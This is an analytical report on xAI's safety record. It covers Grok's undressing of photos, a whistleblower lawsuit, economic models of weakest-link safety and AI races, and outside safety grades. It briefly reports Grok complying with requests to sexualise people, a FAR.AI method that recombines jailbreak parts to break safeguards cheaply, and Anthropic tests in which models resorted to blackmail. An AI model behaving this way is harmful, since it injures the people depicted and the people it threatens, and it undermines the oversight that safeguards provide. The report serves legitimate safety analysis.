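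Musk said that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, that it refuses illegal requests, and that xAI fixes the unexpected results that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produces. His denial does not address most of the findings, which concern bikinis and underwear. Hacking is also a poor explanation for most of the images, because the words that stood out in the requests Bouchaud collected were the ordinary words "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini".

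A better explanation is that xAI had decided to permit more sexual content. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, traced the change to the spring of 2025, when xAI asked staff who train Grok to sign a waiver about working with such content. The company had earlier told reviewers to skip this material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but by the summer it had dropped that rule for some of them. One worker estimated that Grok was already complying with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images, while Musk pressed for a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok. Daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December.

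xAI had not chosen to permit images of children. Its own use policy forbids them, as the Arizona Daily Star reported, and in a later statement to Scripps News, responding to state lawsuits over the images, the company called such material "abhorrent" and said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. But once xAI allowed Grok to sexualise photos of strangers, it needed a reliable way to exclude children. X normally finds child abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images, and a picture that Grok has just made is in no database.

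### Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, has given the most detailed account from inside the company. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. His claims, in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), are one side's allegations.

Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI gave safety too few resources. He says he took this complaint to his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could provide usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger biological tests and more training for Grok to refuse dangerous questions. According to Kim, Ba responded to such concerns with "AI safety is useless" and was untroubled when Kim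 said Grok might help someone develop anthrax.

Kim's lawyers blame Ba rather than Musk. They write that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba did not carry out his directives. They also allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented unspecified "aspects of the model" to avoid tests of Grok Code 1 that European rules required, until Musk intervened. The model is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, which broke xAI's own honesty limit. On 15 September Ba dismissed Kim, who had planned to present findings on Grok's racial and political bias to xAI's leaders that week.

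Kim's account calls for caution, partly because he is seeking damages, including for company shares he lost when xAI dismissed him. A week before the suit, the Center for AI Safety announced him as its president, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Hendrycks, a central witness in Kim's account, directs the same organisation. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit. Kim says he sent a written report to xAI's legal department in August 2025, so documents could confirm or refute part of his story.

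Kim's favourable picture of Musk and the Washington Post's findings on sexual content may both be accurate, despite the tension between them. An owner can want his company to pass its legal tests and also want a racier chatbot. Kim's lawyers themselves attribute the July incident to clumsy instructions meant to correct a bias in Grok, at a time when Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything "woke".

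### How many people worked on safety?

Other reporting supports Kim's complaint about resources. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as help with cyberweapons, had two or three members, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people in similar roles. In early December 2025, the month image editing came to X, three of the senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

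Ba left in February 2026, within a day of another co-founder, and xAI lost at least six other researchers in the same few weeks, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Fortune describes Ba as the leader of xAI's research and safety efforts. If Kim is right about him, the person in charge of safety at xAI thought it was useless. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes a former employee who says "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and claims that the models went through little or no safety review. This employee says that xAI let the safety staff go, while Kim's lawyers write that most of them left after Kim's dismissal.

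xAI did not answer the Washington Post's questions about any of this. It did advertise new safety jobs after the image scandal, including a technical post on abuse, spam and child safety. At a staff meeting on 11 February, Musk divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, image and video generation, and software agents. Safety was not among them, though safety staff could work inside each one. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

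### Do these failures predict worse ones?

xAI could tolerate a crude chatbot and still guard carefully against questions about pathogens, because the safeguards are largely separate. It blocks dangerous biology and chemistry with filters that do not depend on how polite Grok is, and none of the accounts of the three incidents describes a failure of those filters. Six months after the image scandal, Grok 4.5 refused nearly all the dangerous biology questions in xAI's own tests. A polite chatbot is not necessarily safe either. Nolan describes experiments by Anthropic in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and others often resorted to blackmail when the testers left them few other options.

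The offensive content is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Its causes are stronger evidence, some more than others. The May incident is a serious warning because in 2025 xAI also relied on written instructions to make Grok refuse to help with crimes. Somebody who could add a paragraph about South Africa to Grok's instructions could perhaps have deleted the ones about crime too, although the filters would still have blocked many questions about biology.

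The July incident suggests that the model underneath Grok's instructions does little to resist harmful prompts. A report at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with an earlier Pentagon decision not to use Grok told the newspaper that xAI had done too little to attack its own model in search of weaknesses. The agencies' leaders were less worried. A General Services Administration official said the agency had followed its procedures and stood by its decision on Grok, and the Pentagon said it looked forward to deploying the model. Most people use Grok with its safeguards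 on, but a model this compliant depends heavily on them, and xAI lost control of one of them in May and July.

Grok posts many of its answers on X, where anyone can see them, while a rival's chatbot may say something just as bad in a private conversation that nobody reports. A simple count of scandals therefore makes xAI look worse than its rivals by an unknown amount. But publicity also got these failures fixed. Users complained at once, and xAI still needed 16 hours to disable the faulty update in July and two weeks to stop Grok's account on X from undressing people. Someone who asks Grok for help with a pathogen does so in private and has no reason to report a good answer. xAI has to find that failure through its own testing and monitoring, which for most of 2025 was the job of two or three people.

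The image scandal is mainly evidence of how xAI's managers set priorities when a safeguard stood in the way of growth. If they treat other safeguards the same way, the danger is greatest where customers want the risky ability. Few customers want help with viruses, so a biology filter loses xAI little business. Many want a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and xAI advertises this as a strength. Grok 4.5's test results loosely fit this pattern. The model complied with harmful or borderline hacking requests more often than it answered dangerous biology questions, although some of the borderline requests may have deserved an answer.

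## When does the least careful developer set the risk for all?

The danger a permissive model poses to people who never use it depends partly on how well other developers' precautions still protect those people when one developer is careless. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1980s. One careless member can ruin a group's protection, weaken it a little or make no difference, depending on how the members' efforts combine.

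### Three ways for precautions to combine

A public good is something like flood protection, which benefits everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with two other rules. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n members and X for the protection that the whole group gets. Then:

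- under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ;
- under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest single effort;
- under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest single effort.

Suppose three developers put 2, 6 and 8 units of effort into safety. The group gets 16 units of protection under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 8 under the best-shot rule. If the most careful developer then raises its effort from 8 to 10, the group gains 2 units of protection under the sum and best-shot rules and none under the weakest-link rule.

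AI has risks of all three kinds. Spam and fake product reviews roughly follow the sum rule, because each developer's lapses add to the total. Deliberate misuse, such as searching for a model that will help with a weapon, is closer to the weakest-link rule, and so is the theft of model weights. A thief who copies a model from the worst-guarded frontier developer has a frontier model, however well the others guard theirs. Safety research mostly follows the best-shot rule, because every company can copy a good method once somebody has published it. But each company still has to use the method, so the least careful one matters again.

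Few real risks fit one rule exactly. Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for the cases between the sum and the weakest link:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ is now the smallest effort, x₂ the next smallest, and so on. If every weight w is 1, this is the sum rule. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With weights that shrink from w₁ onwards, the least careful member matters most but the others still count. AI misuse probably belongs here. A would-be attacker may not know which model is the most permissive, or may give up after two or three refusals, so a careful developer's refusals keep some of their value.

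Hirshleifer concluded that the weakest-link rule should produce less free riding than the sum rule. A farmer who neglects his stretch of a dyke floods his own land, and his neighbours' work cannot protect him. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Free riding is worst under the best-shot rule, because each member hopes that somebody else will make the one effort that counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ordering in the laboratory.

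That is encouraging only if the members are alike. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives each member i the payoff

P(X) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ,

where P(X) is the probability that the system holds, vᵢ is what this is worth to the member, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. Each member adds effort until the extra safety is no longer worth its cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the member with the lowest ratio of v to c stops first, and the others have no reason to go further. If all members have the same v and c, they reach the best level for the group without any outside help. If the members differ, the one who cares least, or for whom care is most expensive, decides for everyone.

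Frontier developers differ from each other, and unlike Varian's members, they are not the only people at risk. Most victims of an engineered virus would be strangers to the company whose model helped make it, so even identical developers might take much less care than the public would want. Adding developers also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. If each company independently has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance of at least one careless company is 34% with four companies and 65% with ten.

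### The minimum-effort experiments

Even people who all want the best outcome can fail to reach it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned the weakest-link rule into a game that students played for money. In each round every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned

$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

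Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. When all the others choose 7, a player who chooses a lower number earns less (60 cents less for choosing 1), so the only reason to choose a low number is the fear that somebody else will.

In groups of 14 to 16, that fear was enough to drive effort down. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that players' efforts varied widely at first but fell quickly, and 72% of players had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When players stayed in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Only players in fixed pairs could hope to influence their partner's later choices.

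The players had understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of the players in the large groups immediately chose 7, the highest level, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, and players could lose by being the only ones to choose a high level, 84% of the same players fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

Group size matters a great deal here, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several versions of the game. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

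| Players | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs show why even three is difficult. Suppose players consider only 7 and 1. Choosing 1 earns a certain $0.70, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if anyone does not. So 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. With one partner, a player needs to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. The confidence needed in each player rises to about 84% with four others and about 95% with fifteen.

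AI companies have some advantages over these students, since they know who their rivals are, meet them again with every new model, and can talk to them. Weber notes that talking helps small groups coordinate, though large groups still find it difficult. The companies also have a disadvantage that may matter more. A company might prefer that its rivals be careful while it is not, whereas every student in the game earned most when everyone was careful.

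### People who cooperate only if others do

A conditional cooperator holds back only as long as enough others do. The students behaved this way, and some AI developers have written a similar condition into their safety frameworks. This competitor clause lets a developer relax its rules if rivals have not adopted similar ones. Whether one careless company can lead the rest of the industry to relax its rules depends on how many such companies the others will tolerate.

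Suppose that one of five developers is careless from the start. Company A will stay careful only if all four of the others do, B needs three careful others, C needs two and D needs one. A therefore stops being careful. That leaves B with only two careful others, C and D, so B stops too, followed by C and then D. A small change in A's requirement would prevent this. If A also needed only three careful others, A and B would each have three, and all four companies would stay careful.

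The outcome also depends on whose behaviour the cooperators watch. In a related experiment that Crawford describes, players in groups of nine earned more if they stayed close to the group's median effort, and more again if that median was high. With a few minor exceptions, the groups settled within ten rounds at whatever median they had started with, rather than sliding to the lowest effort. One careless player can hardly move a median, so if developers take their standards from a typical rival, a single company with low standards should do little damage to the rest. If they compare themselves with the worst rival, that company can lower standards at all of them.

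Weber's experiment suggests that a large group can stay careful if it starts small, grows slowly and shows newcomers its record. Weber started with pairs and added players until there were twelve. Several of these groups stayed above the lowest effort, some of them at the highest, provided that newcomers had seen the group's record before they joined. When newcomers had not seen it, the groups fell to the lowest effort, as did all five groups that began with twelve players. This is mildly good news for an industry that a new company enters every year or two. But Weber's newcomers earned most when everyone was careful, so the experiment did not test what happens when a newcomer knows the standards and decides that they are not worth following.

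In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), players could choose whom to play with. In groups of 8 and 24, careful players shut out careless ones, who lost income and soon raised their effort. Eventually everyone chose the highest effort level, 7, and played with everyone else. Welfare was 40% to 60% higher than in groups where players could not choose their partners. This worked because a player who was shut out could no longer lower anyone else's earnings. AI developers can do this only in part. They can exclude a careless rival from a joint research project or stop sharing information about new attacks with it. But they cannot keep its chatbot away from someone who wants help with a virus, and an epidemic would also reach the careful developers' customers.

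### When carelessness wins the race

None of these experiments gives a player a reason to be careless if everyone else is careful. Competition for customers or for a technical lead can provide one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. The model works as follows:

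- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
- With probability s the winner's AI works safely, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

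The trade between safety and speed is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

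s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower s. A high μ raises it, because talent then decides the race and skimping wins less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
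|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they don't know the capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead in capability divided by e (again up to a maximum of 1), so in the model a large lead makes the leader safer. It is harder to say how long a real leader could slow down without being overtaken, because real leads are difficult to measure.

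Adding rivals or sharing information usually raises the risk, but there are exceptions. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Here only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, shared information can be safer than private information.

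The teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but never about each other's safety, so the result on information is not an argument against model cards. A card that shows how capable an AI system is may well encourage a rival to hurry, but its section on safeguards could reassure that rival that it has no need to cut its own.

In the race model, only the winner's safety counts, so the least careful team sets the risk only if its carelessness wins it the race. A careful team with a capability of 1.5 scores 0.5 after taking full precautions. A reckless rival with a capability of 0.3 and no precautions scores 0.3, so it loses and its recklessness harms nobody. If the rival's capability were 0.6, it would win and disaster would be certain. Because the model counts only one team's safety, it is a poor fit for chatbots, which several companies sell at the same time. It better fits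 the fear that one company will build something decisive before anyone else.

The temptation to skimp on safety depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies which enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less and a race to the bottom is less likely. Askell and her co-authors also doubt that the race has an end. Companies may instead keep competing to stay a little ahead, in which case a careless company can keep up the pressure on its rivals for years without ever gaining a decisive advantage.

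Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely to hold:

- The developers trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others do not.
- A company that breaks ranks while the others cooperate gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The minimum-effort game fully meets the fourth condition, because a player who puts in less effort than the others gains nothing by it. Large groups still failed because the players did not trust each other enough to risk 60 cents. Frontier developers may not meet the fourth condition, and a careless company among them also weakens the first. It gives the others a reason for distrust and raises what a careful company expects to lose by holding back alone.

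Outside pressure could make up for some of this, but Askell and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough. Customers can hardly tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one, and a company has less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers if nobody can hold it liable. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit. They call this a worst case, do not believe it themselves and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true.

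### A worked example with four developers

Suppose that each of four developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given period, and that these chances are independent, so that a disaster at one company makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance that all four avoid it:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

If one developer becomes careless, with a risk of 10%, the total rises to 1 − 0.99³ × 0.90, or about 12.7%. If the three careful developers then halve their own risks to 0.5%, the total falls only to about 11.3%. Even if they eliminated their own risks, the public would still face a 10% risk. The table adds some variations. The percentages are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

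| Situation | Risk from each of the three careful developers | Risk from the careless one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is careless | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| One developer is careless | 1% | 10% | 12.7% |
| The careful ones halve their risk | 0.5% | 10% | 11.3% |
| The careless one halves its risk | 1% | 5% | 7.8% |
| The careless one's models are too weak to do the harm | 1% | 0% | 3.0% |
| The careful ones can stop three-quarters of the harm it would cause | 1% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
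| The careful ones relax | 3% | 10% | 17.9% |
| The careful ones relax, and the careless one's models are too weak | 3% | 0% | 8.7% |

The same proportional improvement removes 4.9 percentage points of risk at the careless company, more than three times the 1.4 points it removes at the other three together. The least careful developer therefore deserves more attention than its market share would suggest. But small independent risks very nearly add up, so the sum rule, with one large item in the sum, describes this example better than a weakest-link rule does. The 1.4 points from the careful developers still matter a lot if the catastrophe is bad enough.

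If the risks overlap completely, the careful developers' extra work does not reduce the total risk. When a single attacker asks all four models for help, and the careless model would answer any request the careful ones would, the total risk is 10% whether the other three stand at 1%, 0.5% or zero. Misuse is probably closer to this case than accidents are, because the same people can try every model, while a fault in one company's training may not appear in another's. An attack method that works on every model would also make the risks overlap, and even a careful developer would then offer less protection than its own tests suggest.

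If a careless developer's models cannot do the harm, it adds no risk directly. The total then falls to 3.0%, lower than with four careful developers, because only three companies pose a risk. A developer's capability therefore matters as much as its conduct. For xAI, this means comparing Grok with the best models separately for each danger, since a model can be strong in virology and mediocre at hacking. The results can change with every release, and a company whose carelessness did no harm for two years can catch up without having learned to test its models.

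The careful developers may also be able to defend the public against what the careless one releases. They might find and repair software flaws before people using the careless developer's model can exploit them, or help health authorities detect a new virus early. In the example, a defence that stops three-quarters of the harm reduces the total from 12.7% to 5.4%, a much larger reduction than the careful developers can achieve by improving their own models. Varian's analysis of attackers also suggests that defence can work, because the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are low enough compared with the attacker's costs relative to its gain. Software may sometimes meet that condition because one repair can protect many users, if they install it. Biology looks less promising because a vaccine takes time to test and produce, while an infection spreads by itself.

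The last two rows of the table show how the total risk changes if a careless developer leads its rivals to relax. If the risks from the other three each rise from 1% to 3%, the total rises from 12.7% to 17.9%. If the careless developer's own models are too weak to hurt anyone, the same relaxation still raises the total from 3.0% to 8.7%. A company with weak models could therefore raise the total risk without causing a disaster itself, provided that its rivals react to it. It is less certain that they would, because such a company may take few of their customers.

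### Four routes from one developer to the rest

A low-restraint developer is one that accepts fewer or weaker limits on its own conduct than its rivals do. It can undermine the others by causing direct harm, putting competitive pressure on them, eroding norms, and reducing political trust in self-regulation. Each of these can happen on its own, and each would leave different evidence.

Direct harm requires a model that is both capable and poorly guarded. The clearest evidence would be an attack in which someone used the least careful developer's model after other models had refused. Such a case might never become public, and waiting for one means learning only after the harm is done. The next best evidence would come from independent testers giving the same dangerous requests to all the leading models, in the versions customers can buy, and checking whether one gives useful help that the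 rest withhold. They would also have to test models that anyone can download, because a permissive chatbot adds little danger if a free model already gives the same answers.

Competitive pressure spreads risk when one company skips tests or safeguards to gain customers or time, and its rivals cut their own precautions to keep up. Showing this would require evidence that customers are moving to the less careful developer because its models refuse less or arrive sooner, and that rivals are loosening their rules in response. The timing of those changes would be weak evidence by itself, because careful developers also compete with each other and might have loosened the same rules anyway. An internal document that names the less careful company as the reason would be strong evidence. It would also help to know whether rivals loosened their rules most in the products where they compete with that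 company, such as coding assistants.

Developers publish model cards partly because their peers, staff and critics expect it, and this norm can erode even if no company loses customers to one that breaks it. If one company releases a frontier model without a card and faces no consequences, the others learn that publishing is optional. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often companies publish on time before and after the lapse, including companies that do not compete with the offender. Other signs of erosion would be later offenders citing the earlier case as a precedent, or critics no longer complaining because nobody expects a card. The norm is holding if rivals keep publishing, criticise the company that did not, and hire staff or win customers by doing better.

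When one company breaks its promises, careful companies lose political trust too, because the reputation of the whole industry suffers. Lawmakers may conclude that no company's promises are worth much. This would show in hearings, votes and the reasons governments give for new laws, if they cite the least careful developer when they reject the others' assurances. Surveys from before and after a scandal could show whether the public draws the same conclusion.

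This route can make people safer even as it undermines self-regulation. A binding minimum standard applies to the least careful developer, who sets the risk for everyone in a weakest-link problem. Varian favours a similar approach to damages in such cases. Making companies pay for every failure, however careful they were, does not generally produce enough care, so he argues that courts should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only the companies that fall below it. But lawmakers who distrust the industry may regulate the wrong risks. After a scandal over a chatbot's insults, they might regulate insults and leave pathogen risks to the same voluntary promises as before.

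## Is xAI the weakest link at the frontier?

xAI is the weakest link for direct harm only if it takes less care than the other frontier developers and Grok is good enough at something dangerous for that to matter. Most of the evidence on care comes from outside groups that grade the developers. The evidence on capability comes mainly from benchmarks, where Grok fell from first place to 12 points behind the leader in a little over a year.

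### How outside groups grade xAI

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts grade the companies in the domains they know and decide for themselves which evidence counts most. The institute then averages the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. In July 2026 xAI got an F and came seventh. It had ranked fourth in both 2025 editions, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its winter *AI Safety Index* (2025).

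Other graders have a narrower scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the text of twelve safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored what companies do about catastrophic risks in seven weighted categories. A dash in the table means the grader did not cover the company.

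| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Dec 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, Dec 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
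| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | – | – |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | – | 1% |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | – | – |

xAI trails Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every measure here, but it is much harder to separate from the companies below them. It scored slightly higher than Meta in both 2025 editions of the index, and DeepSeek and Mistral did worse in 2026. Its framework scored close to the median of 18% and only four points below Google DeepMind's, while Cohere came last with 8%. The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed xAI's missed deadline in May 2025, had asked a simpler question that February: had each of the original signatories kept every part of the Seoul commitments?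 Most had not, including Meta and Mistral as well as xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The percentages also hide large differences between categories. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks, about twice Google DeepMind's 13%, but no more than 2% in any of the other six categories. That table dates from 13 July 2025, before xAI had published a finished framework or a model card for Grok 4.

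Ranking the companies by transparency gives yet another order. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* places xAI in the bottom half of its 2025 ranking, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, which ranked second in the safety index, came second to last among the six companies that Stanford has scored every year.

xAI fell in 2026 partly because the experts gave it an F for current harms, citing the mass production of sexualised images, including images of minors. They also criticised xAI for not testing whether Grok can speed up AI research, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework gives no person or committee the authority to enforce them. The breach of the MASK limit in August 2025 fits that description.

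Another part of the fall may reflect xAI's failure to return the survey that the Future of Life Institute sends every company. This was the first time xAI had not returned it since the index began. The five companies that did took the top five places. Experts cannot give credit for precautions they don't know about, and answering the survey is one of the 37 headings. Another heading is support for an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, a call that a careful company might reasonably reject.

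The grade is also slightly out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the experts had not seen the 30 June framework, in which xAI dropped its numeric limits, or the model card for Grok 4.5. The framework would probably have lowered xAI's grade, and the model card might have raised it a little.

### Do the grades match what the models do?

Most of these grades measure documents and promises. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in a framework, and warned that companies may not follow what they have written. A company could raise its score by adopting a strict rule it doesn't follow. The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct, including results on safety benchmarks, but it has to assume that companies report truthfully because it cannot verify what they say.

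*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research non-profit FAR.AI, came closer to measuring outcomes. It compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse) into their basic parts. Its software recombined the parts into new attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. FAR.AI called an attack "universal" if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one.

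Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. Finding an attack on its hacking safeguards cost $24, and finding a universal attack, one that worked in every subject tested, cost $58. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, about 240 times as much as for Grok.

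This is compatible with xAI's report that Grok 4.5 refused nearly all dangerous biology questions, because a model can refuse nearly every plainly worded question and still answer when someone rewords it fifty times. xAI's tests of the filter on Grok 4.1 had already pointed to this weakness. FAR.AI writes that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If so, xAI could fix these weaknesses without new research.

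Google's result complicates the case against xAI. Google DeepMind ranks third in the index, well ahead of xAI, yet Gemini was nearly as easy to break as Grok. Even if xAI fixed Grok, an attacker could still break Gemini for less than $300. The test also can't identify the weakest developer, because it included no model from Meta, Mistral or any Chinese company. And the dollar figures measure only the cost of getting an answer. The answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook, and how much an attacker gains from it depends on how good the model is.

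### How far behind the best models is Grok?

xAI briefly had a good claim to the best model in the world. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the research firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, as Scientific American reported. Musk suggested that it might discover new technologies within months and perhaps new physics by the end of 2026.

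Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, and a revision changes every model's score, so a score means little except beside others from the same version. In July 2026 Grok 4.5 scored 54 and took fourth place, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). That was 16 points above Grok 4.3 and higher than any of Google's models. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed six developers with a model above 50:

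| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

Grok 4.5 also cost less than a third as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But xAI did not keep up, and by September its gap to the leader had grown from 6 points to 12. On version 4.3.2 of the index, Grok 4.7 scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The earlier gap was measured on a different version, which may space the models slightly differently. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* gives Grok 4.7 a score of 35, which probably reflects yet another version of the index rather than a further fall.

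Musk concedes that xAI is behind. On 10 November, when an X user asked him how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* also quotes his prediction that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months. He offered no benchmark results to support the prediction.

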